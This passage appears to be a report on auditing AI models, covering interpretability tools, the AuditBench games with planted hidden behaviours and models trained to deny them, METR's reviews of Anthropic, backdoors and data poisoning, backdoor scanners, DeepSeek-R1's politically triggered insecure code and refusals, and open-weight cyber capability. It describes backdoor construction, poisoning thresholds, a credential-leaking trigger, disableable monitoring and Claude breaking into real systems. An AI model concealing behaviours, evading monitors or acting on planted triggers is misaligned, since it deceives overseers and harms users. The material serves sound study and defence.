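Most of the individual numbers mean nothing by themselves, because the model spreads each idea over many of them and uses each number for many ideas. A sparse autoencoder tries to untangle them. It is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on a large collection of activations from the model. It learns a long list of features, each of which is a fixed pattern of numbers, and rebuilds every activation by adding up a few of them:

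activation ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant starting point, each d is a feature's pattern, and each f is the strength of that feature in this activation. In the classic version, training adjusts all of these to minimise:

(size of the error in the rebuilt activation)² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first part rewards accuracy, and the second penalises the use of many features at once, so nearly all the strengths end up at zero. λ sets the balance between the two. The auditor then looks up the passages where a feature is strongest and labels it, for example as "praise for a government". If that feature is active while the model writes its balanced answer about trade, she has another lead. The label is only her interpretation, though, and some features don't match any idea a person would recognise. The rebuilt activation is also never exact, so the autoencoder may leave out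 what she is looking for.

So far she has only observed the model. Steering lets her experiment on it. She collects the activations from a set of honest replies and a set of dishonest ones, averages each set, and subtracts. With lists of just three numbers, the calculation might look like this:

honest average (2, 5, 1) − dishonest average (2, 1, 3) = steering vector (0, 4, −2)

While the model is writing, she adds this vector to its activations at one layer, changing (1, 2, 4) to (1, 6, 2). If the model then praises the country it had treated neutrally, the steering may have brought out a concealed preference. It may also just have disrupted the model, so she should check whether steering in a random direction has the same effect.

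Finally, the auditor can fine-tune the model, which Casper and colleagues recommend for finding dormant harmful abilities. She trains it briefly on examples of frank answers to questions it usually refuses, then asks about something that wasn't in the examples. If it gives a detailed and correct answer, it must have had the knowledge already. She also learns what other people could get out of the same weights.

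### Do these tools find planted secrets?

Researchers can't measure how well such tools work on an ordinary model, because they don't know what the tools should find. They therefore hold auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden flaw and someone else tries to find it.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for this purpose from Llama 3.3 70B. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, invented citations, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country, and planted each in two ways. They trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which researchers had observed it. They adapted the second method from 2025 work on auditing by Marks and colleagues.

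The models often confessed to their planted behaviours when asked directly, which would have made the audit too easy. The researchers therefore trained them not to confess, using two methods. The milder one used only examples of answers that hid the behaviour, while the tougher one also used confessions as examples of what to avoid. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training against confession gave 56 models.

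The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing and set that model's system prompt, and in most trials it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten possible hidden behaviours, and it succeeded if any of them was right. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

| Extra tool | Reads or changes activations? | Success rate |
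|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Text completion with many varied prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many varied prompts | No | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with many varied prompts | No | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools all make the model write in an unusual situation. The model continues raw text without the normal chat format (text completion), writes the user's next message, or continues a reply whose first words the auditor has supplied (prefilling). These tools helped only when a second model produced a wide range of prompts for them, not when the agent had to think of the prompts itself.

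Tools that use activations did worse. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, the models that had learned from documents and had milder training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model, and steering towards honesty made results worse on every type.

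The agent's limitations explain part of the result. Some tools produced good evidence when the researchers tested them separately, but the agent used them too little, couldn't pick out the useful results, or failed to turn them into a correct guess. A human expert with more time might do better, as might a stronger model than Haiku 4.5. The models trained on documents may also be unrealistically easy to audit, since other researchers have found that simple methods can recover the training material of some models made this way. Still, the result counts against the assumption that access to a model's internals is enough for a successful audit. It doesn't refute Casper and colleagues, who also base their case on gradients and fine-tuning, neither of which the agent could use.

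Sheshadri and colleagues class their best tools as black-box because the tools need only a model's inputs and outputs. But an ordinary customer of a closed model often couldn't use them. A chat API normally adds the markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's, so the customer can't remove them or ask the model to write the user's next message. Someone who runs the weights controls every input token. For this task, that control helped more than access to the activations did.

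### How much can an audit of a closed developer establish?

Outsiders can't try any of this on Claude or GPT unless the developer gives them access. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors regularly get deep access to non-public information at the leading companies, including staff interviews, records of decisions and, where necessary, model internals. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so readers know how much confidence an audit deserves.

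| Level | What the auditors do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Rely heavily on what the company tells them, and mostly assess a particular system | The best existing practice, and the proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements, and look at the company as a whole | The proposed near-term goal for the leading companies |
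| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted across the company's systems, procedures and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Even the best audits at the time therefore could not rule out that a company had misled its auditors in an important way. Brundage and colleagues point out that financial accounts and food supply chains get stricter outside scrutiny. Several of these researchers work for organisations that assess AI companies and would gain from more demand for audits, but the group also calls for a body to supervise the auditors.

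They warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. For example, Claude Fable 5 came back from its suspension in July 2026 with a new filter, so a test of what it refused in June was out of date. Open weights have an advantage here that doesn't depend on interpretability, because an audit of a downloadable file stays valid for that file, and anyone can use its hash to check that they have the same one.

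### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The best-documented audits of a closed developer are those of Anthropic by the evaluation group METR. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment (unintended behaviour). The argument has eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and others depend on safeguards such as monitoring Anthropic's own AI agents.

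Anthropic removed some passages from its risk report before publishing it but gave METR the internal version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on that version for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they thought this was mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

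The public version discloses that Anthropic's monitoring doesn't cover all use of its agents and that there are simple ways to disable it. It omits the specific weaknesses to keep them out of search engines and training data. This is a sensible precaution, since a future model could otherwise learn how to avoid the monitors. But METR saw examples that the public didn't, and they led it to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public report would have trusted this safeguard too much and had no way to find out.

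Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes after the company commented. In its earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 edition, METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. There is no sign that Anthropic used its considerable power over the review of its work to suppress bad news.

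For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR had access to the best internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with their raw reasoning traces. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) got ten business days of API access with visible reasoning, scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one interview with a staff member. The agreement was unpaid, and Anthropic could edit METR's summary. In Casper and colleagues' terms, this was black-box access with some outside-the-box information. METR did not list the weights or activations among its sources.

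### What happens when auditors move in?

In October 2026, Anthropic gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish all its safety-relevant information because some would help attackers or competitors, so it wants evaluators to examine the evidence and share reasoned conclusions. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic gave up its right to veto their publications, but it can still demand redactions in certain categories, such as customer data and details of model design. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

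The first results appeared on 5 November. METR's second review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the section on AI that speeds up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report would have found it hard to reach either conclusion with much confidence.

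The accompanying study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows a drawback of this arrangement. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company could redact any non-public information from the study, and it said it was removing details that could help other AI developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain about them.

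This makes it hard to treat METR's verdict like a financial auditor's. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature because there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Financial auditors check accounts against established rules, while METR has to use its judgement. Cotra therefore wants the evidence made public, so that other researchers can dispute it and eventually develop standards. Brundage and colleagues reply, in effect, that public transparency isn't enough, since many of the details are legitimately confidential.

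Both are partly right, but Cotra's argument is stronger when the evidence is ambiguous. If a document proved that a safeguard had failed, six trustworthy readers would be enough. When experts who have seen everything still disagree about what it means, more readers would help, but redactions prevent others from seeing the full evidence.

An audit can be useful before the auditors have read anything. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, while preparing material for METR, staff found a set of transcripts the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to around 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.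 Nobody outside the company could have noticed the missing transcripts, and the company might not have noticed them either without METR's involvement.

### Many examiners or deep access?

Any research group that can afford the hardware can examine Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights to look for a hidden political loyalty, for example, then publish its method and let others repeat the work on the same files. Claude's customers can only question the model through Anthropic's products, and anyone who wants to investigate further needs an invitation.

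Training a model on its reasoning traces could make those traces misleading, but Kimi's weights are little help in finding out whether its developer did this. The weights contain no record of how the training was done, although an examiner can sometimes recover fragments of the training text. An auditor inside Anthropic could look through the company's training records and ask the engineers who ran the training. But there are very few such auditors, and the company chooses them and has a say in which evidence they publish.

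A developer could allow both kinds of scrutiny by publishing the weights and letting auditors see its records, or by keeping the weights closed and giving many research groups de facto white-box access. The fully open Olmo 3 comes close, but among developers of the largest models, the two kinds have so far mostly applied to different companies. None of the four companies in METR's pilot made Kimi K3.1 Pro, Ergo, Mistral Large 4 or GLM-5.3.

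## What do the weights leave unknown?

Anyone can look up the lines of source code that determine when the OpenCode harness asks permission to run a command. A person wrote those lines for a purpose and named the variables, so another person can follow them. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro can't be read this way because they are 2.8 trillion numbers that nobody chose individually, and a single number can play a small part in many unrelated replies.

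A source map can restore the readable code behind Claude Code's scrambled program files, but model weights have no original text to restore. The closest equivalent is the training data and training code, which most developers of open-weight models do not release. Interpretability tools recover some of the patterns inside a model, but nobody can yet read the weights and list everything the model would do.

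Open weights are therefore transparent only in a limited sense. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), the institute's director, James Landay, calls such releases "open distribution", because outsiders can run the model but can't see how the developer made it or why it behaves as it does. The claim about behavior is a little too strong, since people with the weights can experiment on the model and sometimes work out why it gave a particular answer. But they have to know which answer to investigate. If a model misbehaves only in rare circumstances, they could have the weights for years without noticing.

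### Hidden triggers

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes backdoors from ordinary malware. Attackers put ordinary malware in the code that comes with a model, where malware scanners can look for it. A backdoor is in the weights, mixed in with everything else the model has learned, and a trigger such as a particular phrase sets it off. The agent in *SilentCall* (2026), for example, worked normally, but if the system date was in 2026 it also made a tool call that leaked credentials.

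Searching for any phrase that changes a model's behaviour would turn up far too many harmless ones. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* gives the example of "Respond Spanish:", which changes how a normal model behaves. The post argues that defenders have to know what kind of harm they are looking for.

Some backdoors may be impossible to find even with the weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for certain simple models, under standard assumptions from cryptography. In the paper's hypothetical example, a bank pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it get the decision it wants on any application by changing it very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount.

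One of their methods works for any classifier, which is a model that sorts inputs into categories. It uses digital signatures, codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a signature check that runs alongside the model and overrides its decision whenever an application contains a valid signature. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The bank could not detect this backdoor by sending test applications. If it examined the weights, it might notice the signature check, but without the key it couldn't find an application that triggers the backdoor.

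Another method hides the backdoor even from someone who has both the weights and the training data. It covers two kinds of network with a single hidden layer. One of them calculates:

decision = sign of [w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + w₂ cos(2π(g₂·x + b₂)) + …]

Here x is the application, written as a list of numbers. An honest company draws every g and b at random and trains only the w's, while a dishonest one draws numbers that look random but have a secret pattern. When the dishonest company adds its key to x, the angle in every cosine shifts by about half a turn, so the cosines and their sum change sign and a rejection becomes an approval. Telling these numbers from truly random ones is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers believe are infeasible to solve. The version for the other network, which uses a simpler function,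 ReLU, instead of cosines, relies on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern in random data.

This does not prove that a backdoor can be hidden so well in a language model, which has many more layers and whose developers train all the weights instead of leaving some random. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their best-hidden backdoors would survive such training. But if their assumptions hold, no efficient test can rule out a backdoor in every possible model from an untrusted maker.

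The theory is more encouraging about poisoning, which means planting a backdoor by slipping bad examples into the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an attacker who works only through the labels on such examples can't get this kind of protection. The poisoned model has to learn to recognize the trigger from examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training, and so could learn any trigger the model can. But those must include examples of the trigger, which someone checking a downloaded model usually doesn't have. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who write a backdoor directly into the weights.

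### How many poisoned documents does it take?

Developers train models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier researchers assumed an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of that text, which would be an enormous amount for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, so training the largest models used far more text than training the smallest. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount.

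The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set. Each document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every size. For the largest model, these made up a tiny share of the training text:

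250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 tokens, out of 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

These experiments taught models to produce gibberish, which is easy to teach and of limited use to an attacker. The team didn't test whether a backdoor from this first stage of training survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The largest model was also about 200 times smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it is unclear whether 250 documents would be enough to backdoor a model of that size. But *SilentCall* also found that the number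 of poisoned examples, not their share, determined whether the model learned its backdoor, so the pattern isn't limited to gibberish.

Developers of closed models face the same risk, because they train on web text too. With open weights, an attacker can also fine-tune a backdoor into a good model and upload the result for others to download.

### DeepSeek-R1 and sensitive words

A model can also react to particular words without anyone having planned it. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 50 programming tasks, with a system prompt that described who the code was for. The security company's researchers ran the published weights themselves, so DeepSeek's own filters couldn't interfere. They sent each task five times with each of 121 versions of the system prompt, for a total of 30,250 requests. Another language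 model graded the security of the code. When the researchers compared its grades with a human's for 85 replies, it had identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt had no extra detail, which was a good rate for its day. Technology Decisions' *CrowdStrike says it found a killswitch in DeepSeek* gives rates of 16% for a Western reasoning model with 120 billion parameters and 51% for an older type of Western model with 70 billion. R1's rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet.

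R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, while Western models almost never refused. R1 often wrote a detailed plan for the code in its reasoning trace, then refused in a one-line reply.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training R1 to comply taught it to associate certain groups with something bad, which then affected its code. In other models, researchers have seen narrow training change unrelated behaviour, which they call emergent misalignment. But CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to establish the cause in R1.

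The effect may also be smaller than it looks. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, complains that CrowdStrike gives a rate for only one very specific scenario and suspects that the others were less striking. Each version of the prompt had 250 replies, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 at the normal rate. Among 121 versions, a few would be well above average by chance, so the most striking one probably exaggerates the effect. CrowdStrike does report statistically significant increases for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, so the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

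With the weights, the researchers could show that the refusals came from the model and not from a filter, but they couldn't determine why the code got worse. For that, they would have needed the training data or a record of how DeepSeek trained the model on political topics.

### What do backdoor scanners find?

In 2026, several teams published tools that look for backdoors in open-weight models. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe Microsoft's scanner, which takes advantage of the fact that poisoned models often memorise the examples that poisoned them. It has four steps:

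1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message. The model continues from there, often with text from its training. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings.
2. It groups the outputs and picks out strings that keep recurring.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and measures whether the model processes the string separately from the question, whether its output becomes more predictable, and whether the reply differs from the normal one.
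4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them drastically changes the model's replies.

The scanner caught 36 of 41 models that repeated a fixed sentence after a trigger, and five of six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, because part of the phrase is often enough to set off the backdoor. In most of the misses, the scanner either failed to isolate the trigger from the memorised text or ranked it too low. For insecure code, the scanner's last step also used a program that checks for vulnerabilities, so the operator has to decide in advance which harms to measure. The tested models had at most 14 billion parameters, and all the triggers were fixed phrases. Microsoft itself recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

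Some backdoors respond to a topic or tone instead of a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) looks for these by training a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. These prompts don't include the trigger, so the imitator never learns the hidden behaviour. The researchers then look for prompts on which the two models still differ.

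One of their test models answered with a Voldemort quote when a user was obsessive about Harry Potter. The method ranked prompts on related subjects near the top, so an auditor would know where to look, but not what the trigger was. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, it scored 0.78 for this model, compared with 0.18 for a random order. It scored only 0.40 for a model whose trigger was a code word. The researchers had added a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, assuming that any large collection would contain some. Their own backdoor left only weak signs of memorised training examples, so a scanner like Microsoft's might well miss it.

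*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test of about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. It assumes that the auditor has the weights and knows which harmful behaviour to look for, but does not know the trigger. Gradient-based searches never found the planted trigger, but kept finding other strings that got past the model's refusals.

Trying about 24,000 tokens one at a time identified the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective, but only because the researchers had put the trigger on the list. A real auditor wouldn't have that help, and a two-token trigger could be any of 576 million pairs of those tokens. No method found every backdoor. However, many of the poisoned models were unusually easy to jailbreak in general, which could at least make an auditor suspicious.

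An auditor who finds the trigger may still struggle to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found that some internal features detected a trigger almost perfectly but didn't control the model's response to it. A positive scan is worth taking seriously, but a clean scan of Kimi K3.1 Pro would be weak evidence that it has no backdoor, because the model is 40 times the size of the largest one in these tests.

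### Tracing a reply to the training data

With a fully open model, outsiders can look for the source of a behaviour in the training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that does this for the Allen Institute's OLMo models by searching for exact matches between a reply and the training text. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, this text consists of 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a short biography of the singer Celine Dion. OLMoTrace would process it as follows:

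1. **Find matches.** Starting from each word of the reply, it finds the longest passage that also appears in the training data. An index lists the training text in alphabetical order from every possible starting point, so the tool can look passages up as if in a dictionary. It drops any match that lies inside a longer one. One match in the biography is "Her career took off when she won the 1988".
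2. **Keep the unusual ones.** It multiplies together the frequencies of all the tokens in a match. Long passages with rare words get the lowest scores, and the tool keeps about one match for every 20 tokens of the reply.
3. **Fetch documents.** It retrieves up to ten documents for each match.
4. **Merge.** It joins overlapping matches and combines excerpts from the same document.
5. **Rank.** It puts the documents whose wording is most relevant to the question and the whole reply at the top.

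In tests on replies averaging 458 tokens, the search took about 4.5 seconds. The user can then open a document and often see which web page it came from.

Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as the cause of a reply. Many web pages cover Dion's victory in the 1988 Eurovision Song Contest, and the model might have written the same sentence without the page on the screen. It might also have learned the fact from a page in French, which an exact search for English words would miss. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found a similar problem with code. Renaming the variables in longer passages often kept OLMoTrace from ranking the true source first, because every new name breaks the match. A match also isn't evidence that a statement is true, since the web page may be wrong.

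### Finding test questions

Access to the training data also helps auditors check whether a model was trained on the questions in a test. They can search the data for the text of each question, and if it appears with its answer, they should discount the model's score. If they find nothing, the model may still have been trained on a translated or reworded version.

Partial matches take some judgement to interpret. An OLMo model correctly solved a problem from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and OLMoTrace found one line of its working in the training data. The line is the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten, a standard step in many problems, so this match doesn't show that the model had seen the question.

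Auditors who have only the weights can give the model the first half of a question and see whether it produces the rest word for word. This can catch questions the model has memorised, but a model may benefit from having seen a question without being able to recite it.

### Repeating the training

The best way to find out whether a document caused a behaviour is to train the model with and without it. Training from scratch each time would be far too expensive for most researchers, but some fully open releases include snapshots from different stages of training, which researchers can start from instead.

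Souly and colleagues used training snapshots of Pythia, whose developers also published the code and settings needed to continue training. The researchers resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point, added poisoned text to the batches that followed, and measured how many poisoned examples it took to make the model switch from English to German after a trigger. Nobody outside DeepSeek can run a similar experiment on R1's political training.

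Poisoned documents are hard to spot even when the training data is published. In a collection the size of OLMo 2's, 250 of them would be about one in every 13 million, and a reader wouldn't know what to look for. But once someone has found a suspicious phrase, they can search the data for documents that contain it. The data would not reveal a backdoor like the one that Goldwasser and colleagues hid in a model's random numbers. To prevent that, outsiders would have to supply the random numbers, or the developer would have to prove that it had drawn them honestly.

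Publishing training data also has drawbacks. The text can contain personal information and copyrighted work, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their tool makes such material easier to find. Mozilla's survey found that few developers publish even a full description of their training data, and Landay sees the same gap at American and Chinese companies. Most experiments on fully open models therefore use small ones, and their results may not apply to a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has nearly 90 times as many parameters as the largest Olmo 3. Landay wants universities to build leading-edge models themselves, because they can commit to longer projects than companies and publish work for others to check.

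## Do open weights speed up misuse more than closed models do?

Criminals can download Kimi K3.1 Pro as easily as researchers can. With enough hardware, criminals can use it for fraud or hacking without the developer finding out. But people misuse closed models too, and attackers had plenty of tools before either kind existed. A fair judgment of open weights therefore depends on how much harm they add beyond what closed models and older tools already make possible.

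### What developers lose when they release weights

The developer of a closed model can limit misuse by training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering inputs and outputs, banning suspicious accounts, and fixing weaknesses as people find them. Most of these measures work only because every request passes through servers the developer controls.

Someone who downloads a model's weights can remove its trained refusals and doesn't get the developer's filters. The developer can't see what people ask their own copies, or recall the copies if the model turns out to be more dangerous than expected.

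*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes five properties that set open models apart. More people can get them, and users can adapt them more freely and run them on their own hardware. Developers can't withdraw them or monitor their use. It is hard to have the benefits without the risks, because the developer can't see how a model is used on someone else's hardware, whether the user is a hospital keeping patient records on its own server or a criminal.

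Some control over the misuse of open models remains, because many people use them through hosting providers, which know what model they are running and could look for abuse. The largest models also need expensive servers, which most lone criminals would have to rent. But a criminal who rents a plain server and installs the model there is much harder to spot than one who uses a hosting provider's API.

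### How to measure marginal risk

Suppose a fraudster uses an open model to write a phishing email. If a web search or a closed model would have produced one just as convincing, releasing the weights made little difference. Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what is possible with the tools already available. Kapoor and colleagues propose assessing it in six steps. They tried the method on automated vulnerability detection, which means using software to find security flaws in other software:

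1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst describes who would attack, how, and with what resources. In this case, the attackers could be lone hackers, small groups or states.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** Attackers already had tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until it crashes. They also need only one good flaw, while defenders have to worry about all of them.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Companies use several layers of protection so that one flaw doesn't expose everything. They also search their own code and pay outsiders who report flaws.
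4. **Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.** Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully used an open model this way. They also doubted that closed developers could reliably identify such misuse, because defenders make similar requests.
5. **Ask how easily defenders can adapt.** Defenders can use the same models and have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
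6. **State the assumptions.** The analysis assumed that defenders would continue to have better tools and would use them, and that more capable models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

They concluded that the marginal risk was low, but that it was high for fake sexual images of real people. Open image models let unskilled people make such pictures of someone they knew, and many of these models could run on a phone. The pictures had already caused harm, and plausible defences seemed hard to find.

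Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse and found that six had an incomplete risk analysis. Those six may still have been right to warn of misuse, but they didn't show that open models had made it worse. The method Kapoor and colleagues used doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits of a release, and it can't account for dangers nobody has thought of.

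Existing tools can still do some of what the newest models can do. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers without a model like Claude Mythos can find many of the same bugs. But models have become far better at hacking since 2024, so the evidence in step 4 is out of date. The assumption that defenders have better tools also depends on the best open models staying behind the best closed ones.

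### How far behind are open models?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, regards the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that leading open models were four to seven months behind closed ones on hacking tasks. The lag was six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

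AISI used two kinds of test. The first consisted of 70 short tasks, ranging from some a data analyst might manage to others that normally require more than ten years of cybersecurity experience. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier.

The second kind of test used simulated company networks. One, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far as the older Opus 4.5. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. The networks also have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms,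 so a model that does well on them might still fail against a well-protected company.

The open models were much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run cost about 85 dollars with either Claude model, 46 dollars with GLM-5.2 and 1.19 dollars with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude. But extra attempts only help if the model sometimes succeeds, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best closed models at hacking.

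The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6 in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a somewhat longer lag for GLM-5.3, using the Cyber ECI, an index from the research group Epoch AI. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results on three new simulated networks with stronger security.

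| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| UK government, 70 short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| UK government, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| US government, several benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
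| Cyber ECI | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models of the time | 6 to 7 months |
| UK government, three newer networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | 4 months, or 5 until the weights came out |

Even a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability, because closed models improved quickly in spring 2026. CAISI used a test called ExploitBench, in which models try to build programs that exploit security flaws. The test covers 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, compared with 38% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 57% for Claude Mythos Preview.

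Kimi K3 was also well behind the best closed models when it came out in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome on ExploitBench, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, which only a few closed models had done before.

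*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a study by Anthropic (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reports that CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model in its September assessment. Kimi K3.1 Pro then matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's new networks, although neither model completed the hardest one. Anthropic had stronger models by then, and AISI judged that the gap had "broadly held".

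These lags may understate how useful open models are to criminals. CAISI switched off the closed models' filters to measure what they could do, both in its own study and in the joint one, but the public can't use the models that way. A criminal must choose between a somewhat weaker open model that complies and a stronger closed one that may refuse or report the request. The open model could therefore be the better tool for an attack even if it is six months behind.

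### Do the safeguards on GLM models work?

GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests CAISI sent it. It also resisted publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals, fairly well. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten exploit-building tasks from ExploitBench. Those tasks have no stated malicious purpose, and defenders also build exploits to test their own systems. CAISI tested the model with its trained refusals intact, so an attacker could get at least as much help from the model as these results show.

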